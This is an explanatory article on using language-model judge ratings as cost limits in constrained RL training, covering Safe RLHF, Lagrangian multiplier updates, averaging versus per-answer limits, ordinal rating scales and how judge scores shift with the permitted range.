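# Using language-model ratings as cost limits in constrained optimization

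## How a model's rating becomes a limit in training

Constrained optimization maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Developers who train language models this way usually maximize helpfulness and limit harm. People cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so a second model or a classifier, called the judge, scores the answers. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The number that counts against an output is its cost, and the highest average cost the developer allows is the budget.

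Developers more commonly include harm in the reward with a fixed weight, so that an answer gains points for being useful and loses points for being harmful. The drawback, according to *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), is that developers find the weight by repeated training and testing, and end up with a balance of safety and helpfulness that nobody chose. Operators instead state their requirements as limits, for instance that a model should assist with at most a few percent of harmful requests. A budget expresses that limit directly, and the training algorithm finds the weight.

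A budget is convenient, but it is more sensitive than a fixed weight to a judge that is consistently too harsh. If the judge scores every answer one point too harshly, the error doesn't matter under a fixed weight, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how the answers compare with each other. A budget compares the judge's average score with a fixed number, so the error shifts that comparison by a full point.

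### From a written criterion to a cost

For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, a developer might write the criterion "the answer could injure someone who follows it". The judge receives the question, the answer and the criterion. Its output varies between systems.

The judge model's output is often a graded rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a judge prompt that lists written criteria, and the judge must rate the whole answer with one integer from 1 to 10. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) has the judge score a single criterion from 0 to 100, using anchor points or any integer between them. An answer with a flaw that critically undermines the criterion's purpose must get 0 rather than 25, and this choice of penalty directly affects any average of the scores. Higher scores are better on both scales, so a developer who wanted a cost would have to reverse them, for example by subtracting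 each score from the maximum.

A judge can also return a probability. Han's scorer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gives substantive, actionable help with a harmful request, and Han uses the probability of "yes" as the cost. If those probabilities are right on average, their mean over many responses equals the share that give such help, so a budget of 0.10 allows one response in ten to do so.

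The simplest output is a pass-or-fail verdict. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge generates True or False for a criterion, and the program converts the result to 1 or 0. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses only costs of this kind, which are 1 if an output violates the constraint and 0 if it does not. The average cost is then the violation rate, so readers can understand the budget without learning a scale. The judge may still be wrong about which outputs violate the constraint.

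A developer can turn a rating into a pass or fail for each output by choosing a cut-off score. Suppose the cut-off is 7 out of 10, so an answer fails if the judge rates its harm at 7 or more, and the budget allows 5% of answers to fail. Papers call both numbers a "threshold", which can be confusing because changing the cut-off changes which answers count as failures, while changing the budget changes how many failures the policy may produce.

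### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own budget. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes text generation as a CMDP. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. The process stops when the model produces an end marker.

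In the general definition, costs add up step by step, with later steps discounted. A judge that reads only finished answers makes things simpler. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, where the cost scale has its zero between safe and harmful answers, assign the whole cost to the last token and nothing to the tokens before it. Each answer then has a single cost, and the problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

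Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is the average reward of the answers it writes, J_C(π) is their average cost, and d is the budget. To solve the problem, algorithms merge reward and cost into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The symbol λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that is never negative. The bracket is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget. Training adjusts the policy to make L larger and adjusts λ to make L smaller. When the policy is over budget the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L; when the policy is under budget, lowering λ does. That gives the update rule for the multiplier:

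$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$$

The hat on J_C means that the value is estimated from recent outputs, and the step size η sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy.

Suppose the budget is 2.8 on a harm scale from 0 to 10, the latest batch averages 3.0, and η is 0.5. The multiplier λ then rises by 0.1. Suppose also that the policy produces two answers to a question about a medicine. The full answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 6, and the cautious one has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2. Each answer's net score is its reward minus λ times its cost. When λ is 0.5, the full answer scores 5 and the cautious one 4, so training favours the full answer. When λ is 1, they score 2 and 3, so training favours the cautious one. The preference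 changes when λ passes 0.75. Nobody has to choose that value, because λ keeps rising as long as the average is over budget.

Implementations handle the multiplier λ differently. Han caps it at 10 and updates it using a moving average of the judge's scores. Dai and colleagues also use a moving average, but update the logarithm of λ. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the multiplier responds to both the cost reported by the environment and the average raw score of a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The update subtracts a fixed reference level from that raw score, so if the model started scoring every scene 0.1 higher, the effect on the multiplier would be the same as lowering the reference level by 0.1.

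### A limit on the average

The budget limits J_C, which is an average, so single outputs can exceed the limit even when J_C stays within it. Engineers may still call the budget a hard constraint to distinguish it from a fixed penalty, which a large enough reward can always outweigh. The multiplier does make the limit harder for reward to outweigh.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the expected cost instead because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every answer a model might give meets that limit. This substitution is typical of the field. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain that limits on expected cost are popular because the cost then has the same form as the reward. Both are expected sums, so a Lagrangian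 method can combine them with a single weight. The survey also covers stricter forms. A chance constraint limits the probability that anything unsafe happens at any point in an episode, and an almost-sure constraint requires the limit to hold with probability one. Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so most researchers who use them rely on approximations.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness of the average "safety compensation". In their small example, a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. An answer is unsafe if its cost is above zero, and the budget for the average cost is also zero. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the budget although one of its two answers is unsafe. They also took a model whose average was already within the limit, although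 nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average constraint did not make it safer.

They fix this by counting every negative cost as zero before averaging. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 reveals the violation. The average of these clipped costs is zero only if no answer is unsafe. In practice, their algorithm penalizes unsafe answers but does not rule them out, and they report better safety on nearly all prompts.

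Clipping stops a very safe answer from offsetting an unsafe one. But if the budget d is above zero, harmless answers can still keep the average cost within it when some answers are harmful. When costs cannot be negative, the share of outputs with a cost of t or more can be as high as d divided by t. A budget of 2.8 on the 0-to-10 scale therefore permits 28% of answers to score 10, or 40% to score 7, if the rest score 0.

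*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, with a multiplier update of this kind, the average of the cost figures supplied to the update can exceed the budget only by an amount that shrinks as updates accumulate, unless the multiplier hits its upper bound. The result covers the supplied figures and does not imply that any particular policy or episode complies. If a judge supplies the figures, the proof holds even when the judge is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the finished model is to meet its limit, and uses a framework that attaches a probability to compliance.

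### Whether the steps are equal

Averaging ratings makes sense only if the steps between them are equal in size. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the underlying distinction between ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the gap between neighbouring numbers has no fixed size. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, and the zero point is set by convention.

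Stevens classified scales by how their values can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only multiplication by a positive constant and addition of a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A scale that still serves its purpose after all its values are squared is not an interval scale.

A prompt that asks for a harm rating from 0 to 10 does not ensure that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. Suppose a judge rates four outputs from each of two policies, and a developer then replaces each rating with its square divided by 10. This leaves 0 and 10 unchanged and preserves the order of the ratings.

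| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| With a budget of 2.8 | fails | passes |
| Squared ratings divided by 10 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| With a budget of 1.5 | passes | fails |

On the squared scale, A has a lower average than B, so no budget can reproduce the original result, in which B passed and A failed. Converting the old budget of 2.8 with the same formula gives 0.784, and both policies exceed it.

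Moving from A to B makes three answers three points better and one answer seven points worse. That gains nine points and loses seven on the original scale, but gains 2.7 and loses 9.1 on the squared scale. Whether the move is an improvement depends on how bad a 10 is compared with a 3, which the order of the ratings doesn't show. If the developer had instead multiplied all the ratings by 10, the averages would have been 30 and 25 and the budget 28, and the verdicts would not have changed.

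A cut-off avoids part of this problem. If outputs rated 5 or more fail, none of A's outputs fail and a quarter of B's do. After the squaring, the cut-off becomes 2.5 but those shares stay the same, because counting failures depends only on the order of the scores and where the cut-off falls. However, it ignores differences between scores on the same side of the cut-off, so a 5 and a 10 count the same.

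Economists have debated the same problem in happiness surveys, where people pick from ordered answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed that standard statistical models cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups have exactly equal variances; otherwise, relabelling the scale can reverse the finding. Policies A and B have unequal variances, since A's ratings do not vary. A reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, derives a test of whether relabelling can overturn a given regression result, and some results cannot be overturned.

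An order-preserving relabelling of the scale also cannot reverse some comparisons between policies. If policy C has the ratings 0, 0, 3, 3, then at every point on the scale it has no more outputs at or above that point than A has, so no such relabelling can give C the higher average. Relabelling can still change whether either policy stays within a budget, because it can raise both averages above a fixed number or lower both below it.

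How unequal the steps are in real judges has to be measured, and there is some evidence of problems. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch analysis, a method from educational testing that estimates where on an underlying scale a rater moves from each rating to the next. For language-model raters, the insult and status scales each had one step out of order, while the respect and attack scales had none. The models still agreed closely on most items, so agreement does not show that a scale works. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a statistical model from the Rasch family that allows unequal steps and estimates each judge's severity, its steady tendency to score harshly or leniently. According to the paper, treating ordinal scores as interval data produces systematic reversals that collecting more data does not remove.

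Stevens granted that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing it. He said only that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. That is reasonable for a researcher who can look at the result and doubt it, but each multiplier update acts on the average without this check.

### Ranking and level

Much of the work on judges checks whether they rank more harmful outputs above less harmful ones. A budget also depends on whether their average score equals the quantity it is supposed to measure.

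An order-preserving change to the scores does less damage when training uses them only to compare answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training method that samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers have harm ratings of 0, 2, 4 and 10. Their standardized values are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and training moves probability away from the high values. Squaring the ratings first changes these values to −0.73, −0.64, −0.34 and 1.71. The order is the same and training still strongly discourages the most harmful answer, but it now mildly encourages the answer rated 4, which it previously neither encouraged nor discouraged. Squaring would not affect a method that only picked the least harmful answer. Adding one point to every rating would not affect GRPO, but it would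 raise an average cost from 2.5 to 3.5, which would exceed a limit of 2.8.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, measured how far apart the two properties can be. In their illustration, a worker scores five AI-drafted summaries of legal cases from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher means a summary can be used without edits. The worker gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none.

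They then compared 33 judge set-ups, built on models from six families, with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupations. When a worker scored one answer above another, 25 of the set-ups agreed at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges found between 3.0% and 97.9% acceptable, depending on the set-up. On average, 29 of the 33 set-ups gave lower scores than the workers did, and the median gap was 1.18 points.

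Lyu and Thompson also found reversals like that of policies A and B. In more than 7,000 pairs of tasks, a judge reproduced the worker's ordering of the answers within each task, but the two task averages moved in opposite directions. In one set-up, the average score was off by only 0.12 points, but the acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points too high because the scores bunched near the cut-off.

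Only one worker rated each answer, which makes the reference ratings noisy. Random noise weakens correlations, so the judges may rank answers somewhat better than they appear to. Noise alone does not produce an average gap in one direction, so the finding about the level of the judges' ratings is more reliable than the finding about their ranking.

Han makes the same distinction within a single training run: GRPO depends on how the judge ranks answers, while the multiplier update depends on the level of the ratings because it compares their average with the budget. A judge with a biased average therefore shifts the limit by the size of its bias. A developer who sets a budget of 2.8 has to know what a rating of 3 stands for, and whether the same answer would still get a 3 next month, from an updated judge or with other text in the prompt. The developer also needs to know how an error in the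 rating would affect the policy, since the multiplier will respond to a wrong rating as though it were right.

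## Safe RLHF: a cost scale with zero between safe and harmful

Safe RLHF brought constraints of this kind to language models. Dai and colleagues describe it as the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training steers the policy towards answers with a high predicted reward. Safe RLHF adds a second learned model, the cost model, as the judge of harm. The cost model was trained on human labels, not on another language model's ratings.

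### Labels from people

A data annotation firm supplied the workers. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test by matching at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. Each worker first decided whether a question and its answer, taken together, were safe or harmful. The guidelines listed 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violations and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once by harm and once by helpfulness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal ranks better on harm and worse on helpfulness than a complete answer.

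Asking workers about helpfulness and safety separately made them more consistent. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgments, so the cost model was trained on noisy labels.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harm rankings and the safe-or-harmful labels. Both start as copies of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

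### The cost model's loss

Training a model means making a number called the loss as small as possible. Take two answers to one prompt, and let C_a be the cost of the answer that workers ranked as more harmful and C_b the cost of the other. Let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the pair is:

$$-\log\sigma(C_a - C_b)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_a C_a)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_b C_b)$$

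Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability. It equals 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows.

The first term uses the comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, σ(C_a − C_b) is the probability that a person ranks the first answer as more harmful. The loss depends only on the difference between the costs, so costs of 2 and 1 give the same loss, 0.31, as costs of 102 and 101. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the cost at which harm begins. They also cannot make scores comparable across prompts, because workers compared only answers to the same prompt.

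The second and third terms use the labels to set where zero falls, which the comparisons can't do. Suppose the first answer is harmful and the second is safe. Costs of 2 and 1 put the safe answer on the harmful side of zero, and the label terms add 0.13 and 1.31 to the loss. Lowering both costs by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, leaves the comparison term at 0.31 but reduces the label terms' total from 1.44 to 0.95. Training therefore places zero between the two answers' costs.

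Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. Labeling an answer harmful then means ranking it above the boundary answer in cost, which has probability σ(C − 0), or σ(C), where C is the answer's cost. Labeling it safe means ranking it below, which has probability σ(−C). The labels become extra comparisons, and nobody has to write the boundary answer. This assumes that every prompt has a boundary answer and that its cost is the same for every prompt.

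Over three rounds of training, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs the same way the workers had, and gave 85% to 96% of answers a cost with the correct sign. These tests measure order and sign, but not whether an answer with a cost of 5 is as far from the boundary as it should be, and an average depends on those distances.

### What a unit of cost means

If p is the probability that a worker would rank an answer as more harmful than the boundary answer, the cost is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A cost of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1 that the worker would rank the answer as more harmful, and a cost of −10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 against. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the steps therefore have a fixed meaning, unlike those of a harm rating from 0 to 10 requested without further definition.

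The steps measure how predictable the judgment is, not the amount of harm. Suppose every worker would call a crude insult harmful, but workers disagree about a vague tip on doubling a medicine's dose. The insult gets the higher cost, even if the tip could put someone in hospital. A direct comparison might correct this, but no worker compares the two answers because they belong to different prompts.

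The size of the costs also depends on how the cost model was trained. In the second and third rounds, but not the first, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of each cost, which pulls all costs towards zero. Zero was meant to mark the same boundary in every round, but a cost of −3 may not have meant the same thing from one round to the next.

### From every answer to the average

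In place of a limit on every answer, Dai and colleagues trained with a limit on the average cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

Here d is an offset, so the budget is −d. Safe RLHF sets the budget at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Suppose a policy writes four answers with costs of −10, −10, +5 and +5. The average cost of −2.5 meets a limit of zero even though half the answers are harmful. This is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described. Converting the costs to probabilities of harm before averaging gives values near 0 for the two safe answers and near 0.99 for the two harmful ones, with a mean of 0.50.

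Averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to differences between answers that are already clearly safe. If the two safe answers moved from −10 to −15, their probabilities of ranking as harmful would each change by less than one in ten thousand. The average cost would still drop from −2.5 to −5 and satisfy the stricter budget of −3, even though the two harmful answers had not changed.

Dai and colleagues introduced the offset to control the probability of harmful answers, but an average of log-odds does not determine that probability. If harmful answers score +5 and safe ones score −10, a budget of −3 allows up to 47% of answers to be harmful. If safe answers score −4 instead, the same budget allows up to 11%.

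This happens with trained models too. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a policy under an average-cost limit of zero, using a published cost model of the Safe RLHF type. They sampled 10,000 answers from the policy they selected as the best within the limit. The average cost was −0.58, with a spread of 16.70. If the costs were distributed symmetrically, nearly half the answers would be above zero. The average can still meet the limit because a few very low scores can offset many that are slightly too high. One of the policy's sample answers gives steps for smuggling goods across a border. For the first Safe RLHF policy, Liu and colleagues measured an average of −11.64 and a spread of 10.14.

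When Peng and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Safe RLHF, its average cost reached −6.92, but 23% of its answers had costs above the limit of zero. Their method, which counts negative costs as zero, reduced that share to 9%. Other successors have changed the constraint itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that constrains the distribution of costs instead of the mean.

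### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model that gave safe and harmful answers in roughly equal numbers. In each round they collected answers from the current model, had workers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the ones that worked to the training prompts.

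Workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. People also compared the models' answers in pairs, and their choices were converted into ratings on the Elo system used in chess. The final model gained 238 points on harmlessness and 364 on helpfulness. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as a second evaluator, the gains were 268 on harmlessness and 245 on helpfulness.

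These large improvements were measured by human judgments of the answers rather than the cost model's own scores. However, they can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the prompts, the cost model, the training settings and the budget all changed between rounds. The workers who judged the final answers also belonged to the project's own labelling team, so the result shows that the policy learned this team's standard of harm.

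To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. Weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

The cost model's loss combines comparisons with safety labels. Safe RLHF also tested the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, without the comparisons, and the resulting policy was much less harmless than the one trained with the full cost model. Without the labels, the scale has no zero, so the multiplier has no limit to adjust against and the method reduces to a fixed weight. The seven fixed-weight runs therefore stand in for an ablation of the labels, although they do not show how a cost model trained without labels would have performed.

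### Wording and meaning

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that costs learned from comparisons can depend on an answer's wording instead of its meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. People labelled it safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model gave it 0.80, on the harmful side of zero. The model gave 0.70 to another answer, which refused to help steal government data and described the method as "dangerous and unethical".

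Pandit and colleagues blame the comparison term for giving some safe answers positive costs. When both answers in a pair are safe, workers still have to rank one as more harmful, and the term then raises that answer's cost. They calculate that five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, which is enough to push a safe answer up to +0.1. However, the loss in Safe RLHF includes a label for both answers in every pair. If the answer gets one label for each comparison it appears in, the same calculation puts its cost at −0.45, which is still on the safe side. A trained cost model may still give safe answers positive costs, but this calculation does not explain why.

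Their measurements are more persuasive. They scored the Safe RLHF policy's answers to 1,000 prompts with both the old cost model and their replacement. The old model classified 94 answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. The replacement classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The old model therefore rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the old model rejected all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

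Such a high rejection rate on ordinary test data could arise because alarming words raise the cost, or because the cost model scores every answer a few points too high. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by replacing the alarming words in an answer while preserving its meaning, and checking whether the cost changes.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with other tests. The old cost model was right about 58% of the time in this test, whereas Dai and colleagues reported at least 85% for theirs. Peng and colleagues found that a published cost model scored 91% of the released Safe RLHF policy's answers at or below zero, while GPT-4 rated only 51% of the policy's answers safe. Their two evaluations used different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the cost model's error precisely, but it suggests that the model is too lenient, whereas Pandit and colleagues found one that is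 far too strict.

### A classifier and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a classifier. They fine-tuned the last six layers of a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The data included jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and harmless answers that contain sensitive words. An answer counts as unsafe if it could assist misuse, whatever the user's intent. The classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so a very safe answer can no longer offset several harmful ones, as it could with a cost of −10.

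The paper reports about 92% agreement with human judgments. Based on the underlying counts, this is the share of answers passed by the classifier that experts also considered safe, with 91% for the Safe RLHF policy's answers and 94% for the new policy's. The old cost model does equally well by that measure (92% and 94%), but the classifier passes many more of the safe answers. These percentages don't measure whether the classifier's average probability equals the true rate of harmful answers, which must hold for a budget on that average to work.

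The second change removes the adjustable multiplier. Training maximizes:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The weight λ stays fixed, and d is again the budget. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective has at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget, and that its average cost exceeds the budget by at most R/λ, where R is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that the best policy within the budget has an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R, the bound doubles to 2R/λ.

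This guarantee, the certificate in the paper's title, covers only the exact optimum, which training may not reach, and only the classifier's average, not each answer or actual harm. With the listed weight of 20 and rewards of up to 10, the permitted excess is 0.5, half of the cost scale. The settings also list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5. If these are budgets, the penalty would stay on permanently, because an average of probabilities can't be negative. If they are offsets, as in Safe RLHF, the budget is 0.4 or 0.5, which allows an average probability of harm of 40% or 50%.

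The fixed weight has to be chosen by trial and error, which a budget was supposed to avoid. When Pandit and colleagues let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. When they fixed it at 30, every answer was scored as safe, but many were much less helpful.

They trained policies with all four combinations of classifier and penalty to separate the effects of the two. The table gives the share of answers that human evaluators judged safe, on the paper's own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts.

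| Cost model | Training objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Each change helps on its own, and together they help more than the sum of their separate gains. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, gave the same ranking on JailbreakBench, so it does not depend only on the paper's evaluators.

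The experiment doesn't show why the classifier did better than the old cost model. The two differ in their loss, output scale, training data and starting model, and the classifier's training data included many jailbreak prompts of the kind used for testing. Dai and colleagues had found that a plain classifier did much worse than a model trained with their combined loss. Resolving this disagreement would require training both kinds of cost model from the same starting model on the same labels, then using each to train a policy under an equally strict budget.

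## Thirteen rating scales for the same judgment

The cost model in Safe RLHF learned where zero lay from human labels. A prompted judge is often given only the lowest and highest permitted scores, which the developer picks for convenience. This choice would not matter if the judge only changed units, as a thermometer can show Celsius or Fahrenheit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* by changing only those two numbers.

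### The same answers on different ranges

The judge receives a prompt to evaluate an answer for correctness, completeness and quality, and to return one number between a minimum and a maximum. The prompt does not define the scores. The thirteen ranges include common ones, such as 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and odd ones, such as −5 to 2, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote and judged the answers. The main comparison uses 2,284 answers from six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, open-ended requests and instructions with explicit constraints. Two more benchmarks add everyday user requests and writing tasks.

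Kim and colleagues converted every score to a common scale from 0 to 100:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

A 4 on the 0-to-5 scale and an 8 on the 0-to-10 scale both convert to 80. If changing the scale changed only the units of a judge's ratings, an answer would get the same converted score on every scale, apart from rounding.

GPT-5-mini did not score the same answers consistently across the thirteen ranges. On the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of the converted scores differed from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0-to-5 scale moves a score by at most 10 points, so it cannot explain these differences by itself. Some of them may be ordinary variation between runs, which the experiment cannot rule out because it has no second run on the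 0-to-5 scale.

Scores moved more often on tasks that need judgment (19.9%) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%). But the rate varies a lot between benchmarks within each group. It is 9.9% for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, and 14.6% for competition mathematics.

Average ratings also differed, even between ordinary scales. The Arena-Hard answers averaged 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0-to-10 and 0-to-100 scales. For the writing tasks, the average fell from 89.9 on the 0-to-5 scale to 84.5 on the 0-to-10 scale.

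### Why 6.2 to 7.2 is worse than 6 to 7

Kim and colleagues then tried narrow ranges in different positions. This time they compared the scores with those on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Range | Most frequent score | Share of answers with that score | Converted to 0–100 | Answers that moved by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
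| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |

The judge gives most good answers a 7.0 whether the range ends at 7.0 or at 7.2. The conversion turns that 7.0 into 100 in the first case and 80 in the second. An odd endpoint does no harm if it is close to the score the judge gives most often. On the range from 1.3 to 2.04, many answers get 2.0, which converts to about 95.

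A preference for round numbers explains the 7.0 but not the 4.6, which is no rounder than 4.7. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism remains unclear. The 59.2% is also less reliable than the 81.5%. An answer that drops from 100 to a converted 90 moves by exactly 10 points, so it should not count as moving by more than 10. But in standard computer arithmetic, 4.6 minus 3.7 comes out slightly below 0.9, which is enough for such an answer to be counted.

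### Stronger judges and clearer instructions

Kim and colleagues compared seventeen judges on science and mathematics questions with known answers. For each judge, they measured how often it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, counting ties as half, and how many of its scores changed by more than 10 points between the 0-to-5 scale and the 0.74-to-1.48 scale.

The better judges were usually steadier. GPT-5.4 ranked the answers correctly 93% of the time and moved 12.7% of its scores, while Llama-3.1-8B ranked them correctly 70% of the time and moved 99.1%. But good ranking did not guarantee a stable level. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5-mini ranked correctly 89% and 91% of the time, yet Llama-3.1-70B moved 94.0% of its scores and GPT-5-mini moved 22.7%. A developer who tested only ranking would see little difference between these two judges. Size did not guarantee stability either, since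 Qwen3-8B was steadier than the larger Qwen3-32B.

When Kim and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions in Chinese instead of English, the share of Arena-Hard scores that changed on the 0.74-to-1.48 range rose from 28.8% to 63.8%.

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies in the prompt: listing every permitted score, and telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. Explaining the endpoints worked better. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, it cut the share of scores that differed from the 0-to-5 scale from 64.8% to 3.2% for one set of mathematics problems. For Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because "fully correct" is less clearly defined for open-ended requests than for mathematics. They tested the remedies only on three unusual ranges, so it is unclear whether the remedies would close the gap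 between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scales.

### Agreement with people

These experiments show that scores depend on the range, but they don't show which range gives the right scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human ratings as the reference. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chat answers.

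Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if the two sets of averages are identical. A judge that always scores items two points too low therefore gets a lower correlation, even if it ranks them perfectly.

| Scale | Human–model agreement | Average gap per item, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
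| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

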